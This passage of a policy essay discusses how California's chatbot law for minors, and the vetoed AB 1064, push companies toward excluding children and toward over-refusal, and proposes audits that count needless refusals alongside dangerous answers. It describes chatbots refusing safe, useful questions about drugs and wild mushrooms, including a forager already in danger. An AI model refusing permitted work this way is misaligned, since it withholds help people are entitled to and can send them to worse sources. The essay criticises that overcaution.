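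California's law creates a different incentive, because a company that keeps children out escapes most duties other than checking ages and publishing a description of how it does so. Excluding every 16-year-old may be cheaper than making the chatbot safe for them. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which the governor vetoed, would have made this incentive much stronger by barring children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. Almost any capable model could produce a harmful sentence under some conditions, so a company that admits children could meet a duty to take reasonable measures much more easily than the bill's standard.

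The amount of over-refusal is hard to predict. No one appears to have published data on how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, or where people go after a refusal. Without that data, neither side can be confident whether strict rules save more people than they send to worse sources.

Legislators can reduce the problem by treating a dangerous refusal as a failure too. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 questions about wild mushrooms, half of which it could safely answer from the details given. A chatbot that refuses all 1,000 misidentifies no mushrooms, but it also withholds 500 useful answers. If the auditor publishes both the dangerous answers and the needless refusals, a company can't improve its record simply by having its chatbot refuse more questions. California's law requires independent audits and public summaries of them, but the audits cover compliance with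 the company's duties, which don't include avoiding needless refusals.

The chatbot would also breach the pharmacist's duty if it simply refused to answer the forager with a full pan, because the forager has already revealed the danger. It has to tell him to take the pan off the heat, keep a specimen for an expert, and ring a poison centre if he has eaten any, but it doesn't have to identify the mushroom.
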